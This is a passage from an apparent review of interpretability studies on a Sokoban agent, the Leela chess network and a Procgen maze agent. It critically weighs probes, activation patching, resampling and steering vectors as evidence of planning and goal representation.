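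| Entity | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No pattern the researchers could identify | 21 |

The 59 path channels consist of the box-movement, agent-movement and combined groups. The other 37 channels include the 21 unlabeled ones. The four channels that mark the next move everywhere are the ones that matched the probes in 2024.

Suppose a box has to go two squares down and then two squares right. A "down" path channel is active on the two squares from which the box will move down, and a "right" path channel on the two from which it will move right. In practice, some channels mark a move with a negative value, and many hold their pattern a square or two away from the place it refers to. Taufeeque and colleagues corrected for this offset by trying all 25 shifts of up to two squares in each direction and keeping the one that fitted best. The 59 path channels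 are not equally clear. Some have definite labels, but one label reads "Very noisy/unclear at the start", and another channel seems to mark only some of the moves to the left.

### Near moves and distant moves

The researchers then measured how well the path channels predict moves at different distances in time. They used AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that the channel is more active on a randomly chosen square where a given move will happen than on a randomly chosen square where it won't. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a perfect channel gives 100 percent.

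The channels that Taufeeque and colleagues call short-term have a high AUC for moves up to about 10 steps ahead. The long-term channels do well on moves more than 10 steps ahead, up to the end of the level. The next-action channels score close to 100 percent, but only for the next move.

A channel with a high AUC is informative overall, but when the event is rare, high activation on a single square does not reliably predict it. The playable part of a level has 64 squares. If a box will move down from just one of them, a channel with an AUC of 95 percent will on average be more active on about three of the other 63 than on that one. Taufeeque and colleagues required this AUC when they labeled channels automatically in other training runs.

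With both sets of channels, the network can store two plans for one square. Suppose the agent will push one box to the right across a square and later push another box down from the same square. The long-term "down" channel becomes active at that square well in advance, while the short-term "down" channel stays inactive until the first box has passed. The long-term activation then fades. Taufeeque and colleagues saw this pattern for every direction, except that the long-term "up" channel didn't fade. This pattern is more specific than general agreement with future moves, so it is better evidence that the labels are right.

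### How much the labels depend on future moves

A channel might match future pushes only because it marks something already on the board. To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reconstruct each channel with a linear regression, predicting its activation at a square from a weighted sum of facts about that square. Five facts recorded whether the square currently held the agent, bare floor, a box on a target, a box off a target or an empty target. Another twelve described the future, recording for each of the four directions whether a box would move that way from the square, whether the agent would, and whether that direction was the agent's next action. They then repeated the regression with only the five facts about the present.

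| Group | Correlation with present and future facts (%) | Correlation with present facts only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 66.4 | 20.8 |
| Agent movement and next action | 50.8 | 13.3 |
| Combined path | 48.0 | 23.4 |
| Entity | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| No label | 40.2 | 15.5 |

The figures are correlations between the predicted and actual activations, averaged over each group. The researchers write that the correlation with present facts is below 20 percent for all channels, but their own averages don't agree. The entity channels should be an exception anyway, since they mark things that are already there. The contrast that matters, between 66.4 and 20.8 percent for the box channels, is still large.

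A correlation of 66.4 percent means that the regression accounts for about 44 percent of the variation in a channel. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the figures lower bounds, because yes-or-no facts can't describe a plan that builds up gradually or a route the network considered and dropped. But the unlabeled channels reach 40.2 percent, not far below the combined path channels. Some correlation with future moves seems widespread in this network, so it can't by itself identify the channels that hold the plan.

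The regression shows that the box channels do not simply copy what is on the square. The researchers say it confirms that the channels compute plans, but the box channels could be marking possible routes instead of intended ones. The five present facts describe only one square at a time, so they leave out facts such as whether a clear route runs from a box through this square to a target. A channel that marked every clear route would agree with many future pushes, even though it was responding to the present board.

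The labels would be even weaker without the agent's later moves. Someone who saw only the activations might notice lines of bright squares between boxes and targets and suspect a plan, but couldn't tell whether the agent would follow those lines.

### Predictive channels that do nothing

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the earlier Sokoban probes, including their own, put weight on both path channels and channels that were only spuriously correlated with the agent's moves.

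A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network chooses its moves using channel P, while channel Q holds a rough copy of the same information that nothing later in the network uses. If m stands for the planned move, written as a number, then

P = m + e₁ and Q = m + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are unrelated errors of the same typical size. Averaging P and Q halves the variance of the error, so a probe that predicts m as well as possible will give the two channels equal weight. That is the right choice for prediction. As an account of what drives the agent, it is half wrong, because changing Q would have no effect on its moves.

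A probe can show that information is easy to extract from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Taufeeque and colleagues support their criticism with interventions, where the agent followed edits to the path channels more often than edits based on the probes.

Reading a single channel is simpler than training a probe and avoids mixing P with Q, but it doesn't solve the problem because Q matches the agent's later moves as closely as P does. The AUC scores and the regression can't distinguish P from Q either.

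### A probe for Leela's third move

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the square where the third move of a puzzle's line lands, counting the opponent's reply as a move. The probe used only Leela's activations for the puzzle's starting position. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the third move puts the rook on h4.

They took the probe's form from an attention head that often links the landing squares of the first and third moves. An attention head computes a value for every pair of squares, which determines how much information passes from one to the other. For Leela's 64 squares that makes 4,096 values. In 29.8 percent of the puzzles, the value linking these two landing squares was the largest of them all. The head gets its values mainly by multiplying the activations at one square by a "query" matrix and those at the other by a "key" matrix, and then taking the product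 of the two results. The probe does the same with matrices of its own:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c )

t₁ is the square where the first move lands, which the researchers take from Leela's output, and t₃ is the landing square to be predicted. The vector h_y contains the 768 activations at square y after a given layer, and h_t₁ contains those at the first landing square. U and V are matrices that each reduce 768 numbers to 32, and c is a learned constant. The expression in brackets gives each square y a score, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities.

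The probe was most accurate after layer 12, where it picked the right square in 92 percent of puzzles. The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of Leela with random weights, reached 15 percent. Guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2 percent, so even the random network's activations contain some usable information about the position. A second probe of the same form predicts the square the moving piece starts from.

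The probe resembles an attention head, but Jenner and colleagues trained its matrices, U and V, from scratch instead of taking them from Leela's weights. They could have used the head's own query and key matrices, but training had not optimized those for this task. They trained U and V on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. The matrices contain about 49,000 adjustable numbers, more than there are training puzzles, so the separate test set and the random network are essential controls. The result shows that the third move's landing square can be extracted from Leela's activations, but not that the attention head extracts it.

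This probe learned from the best line that the puzzle collection lists for each position, whereas the Sokoban probes learned from the agent's later moves. Leela's behavior still affected which puzzles were used, since the researchers kept only those that Leela solves. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, because otherwise nobody could predict the third move without knowing the reply. In 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Results were generally weaker in the other 17 percent. The 92 percent figure therefore applies to forcing tactical positions that Leela gets right, not to chess positions in general.

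The random network is a good control for the possibility that the probe works out the third move from the board by itself. It is a weaker control for the possibility that Leela relies on detailed cues. A trained network might represent that the enemy king is exposed and that h4 would be a strong square for a rook, without representing that the rook move follows the knight move. A probe could get the right answer from those features, which a random network wouldn't have. A closer comparison would be a trained network that fails these puzzles, such as the small one that Jenner and colleagues used to select them. If a probe did much worse on that network, the 92 percent would be harder to attribute to ordinary chess knowledge.

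### Heads that match the moves of pieces

Jenner and colleagues also found attention heads whose patterns resemble the way a particular piece moves. In a "knight head", for example, a square exchanges information mostly with the squares a knight's move away. They inspected patterns in random example positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360, spread fairly evenly over its 15 layers. Because attention patterns change with the position, inspecting them was also a way of reading activations. Labeling the heads required knowing the rules of chess but not which moves Leela preferred.

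Leela's input includes, for each square, a list of the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. It is therefore not very surprising that many attention heads follow these connections, and the heads alone are weak evidence of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the heads help Leela compute the consequences of future moves, but also expect them to serve many simpler purposes. A head that follows knight moves would be just as useful for identifying what a knight attacks now as for identifying what it would attack after a future move, and its attention pattern could look the same in both cases.

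## What changing activations showed about the maze agent's goal

Mini and colleagues tested whether the agent's moves depend on the eleven cheese channels by changing activations while the network ran. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, started by setting channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. The agent became slightly but reliably less likely to head for the cheese, and he noticed no other change in its behavior. The effect may have been small because ten other channels still carried the cheese's position.

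### Borrowing activations from another maze

Suppose the eleven channels carry the cheese's position and nothing else. The network should then work just as well with values taken from a completely different maze, as long as the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues tested this with a procedure called resampling:

1. They took a maze A and generated a maze B with different walls but with the cheese in the same place.
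2. They ran the network on B and stored the activations of the eleven channels.
3. They ran the network on A, stopped at the layer that contains these channels, and replaced their values with the stored ones. The other 117 channels kept their values from A.
4. They let the network finish and compared its action probabilities with the normal ones.

They then repeated the procedure with the cheese somewhere else in B. If the channels encode the cheese's position, the agent should now move through A as if the cheese were where it is in B.

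The test used 200 mazes and looked at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Changing the activations changed the most probable action there in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in maze B, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

The 40 percent is a larger effect than it seems, because the new position often calls for the same first step as the old one, and the agent ignores even real cheese in many mazes. In the examples that Mini and colleagues show, the agent usually went to the borrowed position when that position was near the top right corner, but mostly went to the top right anyway when it was in the bottom right corner.

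The 11 percent is harder to explain, because channels that carried only the cheese's position would have the same values in both mazes, and replacing them would change nothing. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also weakly affect behavior through something other than the cheese's position.

Their appendix contains a second measurement with a weaker result. For 30 mazes, they calculated how much resampling changed the action probabilities, averaged over every free square instead of only at the decision square. They did the same for eleven other channels picked at random. The single-channel figures come from their original 2023 post, and channel 52 was also picked at random.

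| Channels replaced | Average change, cheese in the same place (%) | Average change, cheese in a random place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Channel 55 only | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Channel 52 only | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The cheese's location in maze B mattered for the cheese channels but made little difference for the random ones. Even for the cheese channels, the gap is much narrower than the one between 40 and 11 percent. Replacing the cheese channels also changed behavior more than replacing the random ones when the cheese stayed in the same place.

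Mini and colleagues admit that these figures are somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were completely right. They suggest that an average doesn't show whether there were many tiny changes or a few large ones at important squares. This seems right, because at many squares the same step leads toward both the cheese and the corner, so moving the cheese changes little there. Including these squares in the average makes it smaller than the changes at the forks, where the two routes split.

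The researchers also suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's moves. That explains less, because even an influential channel would cause no change here if it carried only the cheese's position. The channels may also carry the mouse's position, which could explain the change because the researchers used one set of stored values from maze B for every position of the mouse in maze A.

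### Steering with a single activation

Resampling replaces whole channels with activations from another run. Mini and colleagues also tried a much smaller edit, called retargeting. At every step the mouse took, they set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged, and ran the rest of the network as usual. In many mazes, the mouse ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation. In others it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores cheese.

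To measure how well this works across a whole maze, they needed a score that didn't automatically fall with distance, since any long route offers many chances for a wrong step. They used the normalized path probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the shortest path to a square:

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a target is three steps away and the network assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 to the correct actions. Their product is 0.324, so the mouse has about a 32 percent chance of walking straight to the target. The normalized path probability is the cube root of 0.324, or about 0.69. A thirty-step path with a probability of 0.69 at each step would get the same score.

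Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted each free square in turn. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they set an activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. The score reflects how likely the mouse is to take each step along the path to the target, not how often it gets there. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without a wrong move about 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent at 0.695, so a small difference in the score can mean a large difference over a long route. The score also doesn't count cases where the mouse takes a wrong turn but comes back and reaches the target later.

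The scores also have to be compared with a baseline, because the unmodified agent already tends to walk from its starting point in the bottom left toward the top right corner, which makes squares along that path easy targets. With an edit to seven channels, the average score fell from about 0.9 on the path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it. Mini and colleagues therefore divided each score by the unmodified agent's score for the same square. On average the ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit makes the agent more likely to head for distant squares too, though the agent often doesn't reach them.

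Retargeting seems to depend on the large positive value. When the researchers also replaced all the other values in channel 55 with a constant negative number, retargeting worked about as well as before. The main side effect was a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, whose own positive patch they had erased. The eleven channels differ in their effects. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects behavior only in certain parts of the maze.

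Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of these edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. This is plausible, but part of the difference may come from the crudeness of the edit. Real cheese produces a patch of activity with its own shape and strength in each of the eleven channels, while the edit puts the same number in one spot of each. Copying all eleven channels from a run with the cheese on the target square would show how much of the gap remained.

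Another concern is that Mini and colleagues' edit may work through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use, since they chose +5.5 for how well it worked in one maze. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes similar edits to another Procgen agent, which collects three colored keys and then a gem. The summary gives the same warning, because most of the successful edits at a single location required values beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. Resampling is less vulnerable to this objection, since every value it puts into the network came from an ordinary run.

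### The cheese vector

Retargeting gives the agent somewhere else to go. The first intervention that Mini and colleagues tried was meant to stop it from going to the cheese. They ran the network twice on the same maze, once with the cheese and once without, with the mouse at its starting square both times. The difference is the cheese vector:

v_cheese = A(maze with cheese) − A(maze without cheese)

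Here A is all 32,768 activations in the layer, so the vector has 32,768 entries. The researchers then subtracted this vector from the activations at every square the mouse visited in that maze.

At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the agent has to behave as if there were none. The other squares are more interesting because the activations there are different and this result isn't guaranteed. Over 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to step toward the cheese at the decision square. When the researchers instead added random numbers of similar size, the agent's behavior became somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector does more than disrupt the network.

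Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. This is odd if the vector represents how strongly the agent is attracted to cheese, because adding it should strengthen that attraction.

The cheese vector also helped the team choose which layer to search for the cheese channels. According to Turner, who supervised the project, the team subtracted the vector at every available layer and chose the layer where the effect on the agent's behavior seemed interesting. Grietzer then looked through the channels that the vector affected in that layer and noticed channel 55.

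### Weaker attraction or hidden cheese

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese at one place in the maze, rather than weakening the agent's attraction to cheese in general. This could explain why adding the vector does nothing. If the network already detects the cheese clearly, a stronger signal that it is there may make no difference.

The two accounts predict different results when a vector from one maze is used in another. If the vector reduces attraction to cheese in general, it should work wherever the cheese is, but if it hides cheese at one place, it should work only when the other maze has its cheese at about the same place.

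The mazes from seeds 0 and 795 have different walls but the same cheese position, and the vector from seed 0 made the agent ignore the cheese in both. It had no effect in the maze from seed 3. Mini and colleagues found that a vector worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. We would expect about this limit if the vector erased a spot from the network's map, because the channels record positions only roughly.

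If subtracting the vector hides the cheese, the agent should behave exactly as it does in a maze without cheese. It did in the mazes from seeds 0 and 12, but not in the maze from seed 7. Mini and colleagues therefore consider hiding the cheese an important but incomplete approximation of what the vector does. They computed the vector with the mouse at the starting square, so it may contain other differences that don't carry over to the rest of the maze.

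A reader of the original post gave another reason to favor this account. Doing the same subtraction on the input image would erase the cheese from the picture, and the operation should keep working in later layers as long as the network is still mostly decoding the image.

All this complicates the claim that the researchers changed the agent's goal. Another reader asked why they described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" rather than its belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that he used "motivation" for any part of the computation that attracts the agent to a place that depends on where the cheese is. On this definition, changing where the agent locates the cheese also changes its motivation. The definition is defensible, but it makes the claim weaker than it sounds. The experiments show that giving the agent a false cheese position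 can redirect it, but they do not identify anything that makes the agent seek cheese rather than some other object.

### The top-right vector

The top right corner is fixed, but the mazes differ in how close the mouse can get to it. Smaller mazes are surrounded by padding, so their own top right square may be well short of the corner of the full 25×25 grid. Grietzer noticed that the agent was more attracted to the top right when the mouse could get closer to the grid's actual corner. Turner used this to construct a second vector. He altered a maze to open a path to the corner, ran the network on both versions with the mouse at the start, and took the difference:

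v_top-right = A(maze with the added path) − A(original maze)

(A formula in the main text of the later paper has the opposite sign, but a figure caption in the same paper agrees with this definition.)

In the maze from seed 0, the unmodified agent settles in a dead end on the right-hand side. Adding the top-right vector makes it go to the top-right corner instead. Across 100 mazes, adding the vector made a step toward the corner more likely at the decision square, but subtracting it did not make that step less likely. The cheese vector showed the opposite pattern, with an effect when subtracted but not when added. Turner could not explain either asymmetry.

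Both asymmetries would make sense if each vector stood for something that is either present or absent. Subtracting the cheese signal would then have an effect in a maze with cheese, while adding it would change nothing because the cheese is already there. If a maze has no path to the grid's corner, adding the signal for one would have an effect, but there would be nothing to subtract. We could test this by subtracting the top-right vector in mazes that already have the path, which should reduce the attraction to the corner.

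Some of Turner's other results don't fit such a simple account. In the seed 0 maze, adding the top-right vector at half strength had a minor effect and adding it at full strength had a strong one, so the effect is not all or nothing. In the network trained with cheese in the top-right 6×6 region, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in that maze. Subtracting it reduced cheese-seeking in nearly all of the related networks. The exception was the network trained with the cheese always in the exact corner, which ignores cheese anyway. These checks are visual comparisons in a few mazes.

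The top-right vector also transfers between mazes, but its effect varies. The vector from seed 0 sent the agent to the top-right corner in the maze from seed 2. In the maze from seed 28, it made the agent go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from a small maze sent the agent to the middle of a larger one, possibly because the vector represents a particular place on the grid rather than corners in general.

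Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the two did not interfere. This suggests that the network handles the cheese and the corner at least partly separately. It is better evidence for more than one goal than the regressions on maze distances were, but it doesn't rule out a single preference that trades off the cheese against the corner.

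### Directions in the last convolutional layer

The cheese channels are about halfway through the network, and a 2023 student project examined a layer nearer the output. The student compared two mazes that differed in a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 had a high sum when the way to the cheese was up and a low sum when it was right. Channel 73 showed the opposite pattern.

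These signals were almost always correct when the cheese was in the top-right 5×5 region, as it was in training. To test other positions, the student selected mazes where the mouse was at a decision square and the total for channel 73 was above 30. The mouse went right in 98 percent of them, whether or not the cheese was in the training region. But when the cheese was outside that region, going right led toward the cheese in only 33 percent of the mazes and toward the corner in 65 percent. This difference may partly arise because decision squares are closer to the cheese when it is in the training region, and the student did not control for that distance.

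The student then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52 percent of them, up from 40 percent. This confirms that the channel pushes the agent upward. The result is weaker evidence that the channel causes goal misgeneralization, because weakening any tendency to go up should help when the cheese is at the bottom. The student also notes that the experiment does not explain why the channel points to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

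The student found the direction channels by comparing activations, and tested channel 121 by changing its activations. The student did not examine the weights, although the last convolutional layer is a promising place to do so. Only two layers of weights separate it from the action probabilities, so someone could try to trace the connections from channel 121 to the output for "up".

### Later work on maze agents

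Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also studied this family of networks, using activation maps, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output), and tools for grouping similar activations. In two early layers, they found no single channel that activated only at the cheese. In the layer that contains channel 55, their automatic grouping no longer worked well, and they could not say what the groups represented. The cheese channels were much easier to recognize for researchers who moved the cheese and watched which activations moved with it.

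The researchers also checked whether the agent simply prefers to go up. In a maze where the way to the corner began with a step to the left, the agent took that step with 96 percent probability. They again used activations and behavior, not weights.

More recent studies have trained new agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 8×8 mazes in which the goal is an object of a particular color and shape. The agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* is more relevant to the cheese channels because it has several objects to find. The same channels respond to all of the objects, at different levels of activation, instead of each object having its own set. Without intervention, the agent collected the blue key first in 93 percent of trials. When the experimenter added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it collected the green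 key first in 94 percent. Channels that track one object may therefore exist only in agents with one object to find.

### What the weights contributed

Mini and colleagues found and tested the cheese channels using only activations and the network's outputs, so their published claim about the channels does not rely on reading the weights.

Two observations about the network's design come closest to an argument from the weights. The next block of layers begins by setting negative values to zero, so the negative values in channel 55 can't affect the calculations inside that block, although they can bypass it through a shortcut. And because each kernel covers only a small area, cheese in one corner of the image can affect only part of the grid at this layer. Both observations would also hold for an untrained network, because they don't depend on the values of the weights.

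In their 2023 post, Mini and colleagues wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the eleven channels. The interventions left this question open, but examining the trained weights might have answered it. One way to begin would be to read the kernels that take channel 55 as input. Tracing what else feeds the same later channels might also turn up some of the cheese-seeking circuits they missed.

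## What changing activations showed about planning in Sokoban and chess

Mini and colleagues edited the maze agent's activations and made it behave as if the cheese, which is part of the network's input image, were somewhere else. In chess and Sokoban, researchers edited activations that seemed to represent a future move, which the input does not show, and measured whether the agent's current choice changed.

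### Patching one square of the chessboard

Jenner and colleagues patched Leela one square and one layer at a time, using activations from an altered ("corrupted") version of each puzzle. The alteration has to be small, because otherwise the activations differ almost everywhere and patching can't single out particular squares. It also has to spoil the best move for a subtle reason. If an enemy pawn attacked the square the piece was moving to, even a weak player would see the problem with almost no look-ahead. The researchers therefore wanted alterations that changed Leela's choice but barely changed the output of a much weaker network.

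For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred altered positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square. It kept those that cut Leela's probability for the best move to below 10 percent while lowering the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. It dropped those that clearly improved the player's position by Leela's estimate, since the original move's probability might have fallen only because a better move, such as capturing a queen, had become available. From the rest, it picked the position that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

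In the puzzle where White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then gives checkmate with a rook on h4, the altered square was h6, which is on the same file as h4 and so can affect what a rook there would attack. In an early layer, patching h6 did the most damage, as expected, because the two inputs differ only at that square. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook would land two moves later. In the late layers, it was g6, where the knight lands, because Leela computes a move's score partly from the final activations at its landing square.

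The same sequence appeared across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. A move with a probability of 50 percent has log odds of 0, so the new probability p satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.88, which gives p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) = 1 / 7.55 ≈ 0.13.

The move's probability drops from 50 to 13 percent. A move that started at 90 percent would drop to 58 percent and could remain Leela's first choice.

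For comparison, Jenner and colleagues looked at the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. The largest effect among these squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55 across puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 to 37 percent. This is a demanding comparison because it measures the third move's square against whichever other square matters most in each puzzle.

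The landing square of the opponent's reply and the squares the pieces start from did not stand out in the same way. The researchers don't know why. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much representation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

These results are evidence against a crude cue that depends only on the pieces around the knight, but they don't rule out a more detailed one. The program chose alterations that spoil the winning line, which depends on h4, so any network that detects the problem may well represent something about h4. Patching shows that Leela stores this information at h4 and uses it. The information could be that the rook will go to h4, or only that h4 is a good square for a rook.

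### Blocking the flow of information

To find out how the information gets from the third move's landing square to the first move's, Jenner and colleagues examined the attention head that did the most damage when patched, the 12th head in layer 12 (L12H12). They set to zero the single attention value in the head that allows this flow. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the best move by over 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 attention values to zero together had a much smaller effect.

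Leela computes about 1.5 million attention values for each position, so it is striking that one can matter this much. But in most puzzles the drop was smaller than 1.5, so this link can't be the only way Leela uses the third move's square. The link also seems specific to one kind of tactic. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, the result reversed, and removing the other 4,095 values hurt performance more than removing this one. The researchers suggest that the head may do something different in those positions.

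Another experiment tested the piece-movement heads, whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, Leela might use rook heads to work out what the rook would attack from there. The researchers zeroed the attention values that carry information out of the third move's landing square, but only in heads that match the piece making that move, and they left the connection to the piece's starting square intact. Leela could still represent that a rook can reach h4, but the rook heads could no longer carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack next.

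In 60 percent of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5. Removing the same connections in heads for other kinds of piece had little effect, and so did removing connections from a random square. For this experiment, the researchers used only puzzles whose solution continues past the third move, so that the third move had consequences left to work out. (They explain the method with the knight sacrifice, although that puzzle ends at the third move and would not qualify.)

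This is the best evidence for look-ahead in the chess work. The attention patterns alone could not show whether a head computes what a piece attacks now or what it would attack later. Here, no piece of that kind is on the square when Leela chooses its move, unless the third move captures one. A network that computes what a rook would attack from h4, and plays the knight move because of the result, is already close to what Jenner and colleagues mean by look-ahead, even if, as a defender of heuristics could argue, it has learned to do this computation for many empty squares. It is still disputed whether the network connects the rook move to the knight move and the capture that come before it.

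### How behavior decided which positions to study

The researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solves and the weak network does not, which favored sacrifices. The share of puzzles where the first two moves land on the same square rose from 47 to 83 percent, so the average effects describe sacrifices better than tactics in general.

Using only puzzles that Leela solves makes sense, because if Leela misses the winning line, nobody knows which other line it might be representing or which squares to patch. The researchers set the thresholds after looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the results. Still, they used the behavior of two networks to choose the puzzles and the alterations, and they measured every effect by the change in Leela's move probabilities. Only the choice of squares was independent of Leela's behavior, because it came from the solution listed with each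 puzzle. Someone could have picked out h4 without ever seeing Leela choose a move, but discovering that h4 affects Leela's choice of move required observing its behavior.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares lines of play, and they list other limits. They have no precise description of the algorithm that performs the look-ahead, they deliberately chose complicated positions, and chess may reward look-ahead more than most tasks do.

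### Longer lines and rival lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used the same version of Leela to study longer lines and positions with two good moves. He counted moves by both sides, starting with the one Leela is choosing, so the seventh move is Leela's fourth. He took the three- and five-move lines from the existing puzzles and collected about 2,200 new puzzles with seven-move solutions.

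The new puzzles were somewhat easier. The weak network could give the correct first move a probability of up to 20 percent, and Leela had to give at least 50 percent to each of the first three moves but not to later ones. The selection therefore did not ensure that Leela would find the fifth and seventh moves if it reached those positions.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In group 11223, for example, the first two moves land on one square, the next two on a second and the fifth on a third. Patching the fifth move's square had a noticeable effect in most groups, but its size varied greatly. It was strong in group 11223 and barely visible in group 11233. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most groups, and a probe for that square did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the seventh move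 is near the limit of what the network can process. The evidence for the headline result, look-ahead to the seventh move, is therefore much weaker than the evidence for look-ahead to the third.

A later move's square mattered most when the two moves before it had landed on the same square, as in a sacrifice and capture. It mattered less when all three landing squares were different, and least when the player's move landed where the opponent had just moved, as in a recapture. This order held for the third and fifth moves and partly for the seventh. Cruz infers that Leela uses similar mechanisms at each stage of a line. He formed this hypothesis from the same results he cites to support it, and the behavior of L12H12 in group 12334 did not fit it.

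In some groups of longer lines, L12H12 carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's. It also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in five-move lines that don't. No single head stood out in the three-move groups where the opponent does not capture on the first move's landing square.

These findings give some support to both look-ahead and heuristics. A mechanism that works on the third move in one puzzle and on the fifth in another is more like a reusable procedure than a memorized response. But heads that specialize in certain sacrifices and checkmates are what we might expect from a collection of detailed rules for common tactics. Cruz acknowledges that he can't definitively tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

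To study rival lines, he searched about four million puzzles for positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent. Each first move had to lead to a reply and a third move to which Leela gave probabilities of at least 70 percent, and the player's four landing squares all had to be different. He excluded solutions that end in checkmate and required each alteration to suit both lines. Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions. The groups whose patching results he plotted contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

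For two lines of play, A and B, patching the activations at the square of line B's third move often made line A's first move more probable, and patching line A's third-move square often did the same for line B's first move. The attention head L12H12 moved information from the third move's square to the first move's square within each line, but little between the lines. Cruz concludes that Leela considers several sequences of moves.

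The experiment is good evidence that Leela can hold information about two lines at once. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so lowering one move's probability raises the others. Suppose Leela gives moves A and B, the first moves of the two lines, 45 percent each and all other moves 10 percent together. If patching lowers B's score by 1.5, B's share falls to 45 × e^−1.5 ≈ 10 percent before the network rescales the probabilities. The shares then add up to 65 percent, so rescaling raises A to 45 / 65 ≈ 69 percent, although A's own score has not changed. Any network that scores moves separately and turns the scores into probabilities would show this effect. To compare the lines internally, the network would need an earlier step where its evaluation of one line influences its evaluation of the other.

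Cruz did see a connection between lines in puzzles with two different first moves, each leading to checkmate two moves later. He constructed these puzzles himself because the database contained none of the kind he needed. In them, L12H12 also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other. But Leela sometimes chose neither checkmate, and such positions may be so rare that none appeared in its training.

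### Steering the Sokoban agent with probes

In Sokoban, the researchers could write a chosen move into the network instead of borrowing activations from another position. To make the network represent an answer k at a square, such as "left" or "never", Bush and colleagues added their probe's weights for that answer to the activations there:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 25 in which it can push one box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to make 200 levels of each type. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter option. At every step, the researchers added the "never" weights to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the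 long route.

They tested five separately trained probes on each of the three layers and compared them with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer | Agent's path, probe (%) | Agent's path, random (%) | Box's route, probe (%) | Box's route, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probes did better than the random vectors everywhere, but the random vectors succeeded surprisingly often in the path levels. In layer 3 their success rate averaged 27.8 percent with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five random vectors must have worked in more than two thirds of the levels. These levels have only two routes, so almost any disturbance that stops the agent from taking the short one may send it down the other. The layer 3 results for the box levels are more convincing, because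 random vectors almost never worked there.

Another difficulty is that adding the "never" weights might change which squares the agent treats as passable rather than what it intends to do, because a square it will never enter is much like a wall. When Bush and colleagues left these weights out and added only the directions, the edit worked less well, and its success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. They suggest that the agent finds its own path largely by avoiding certain squares and relies less on avoidance for box routes.

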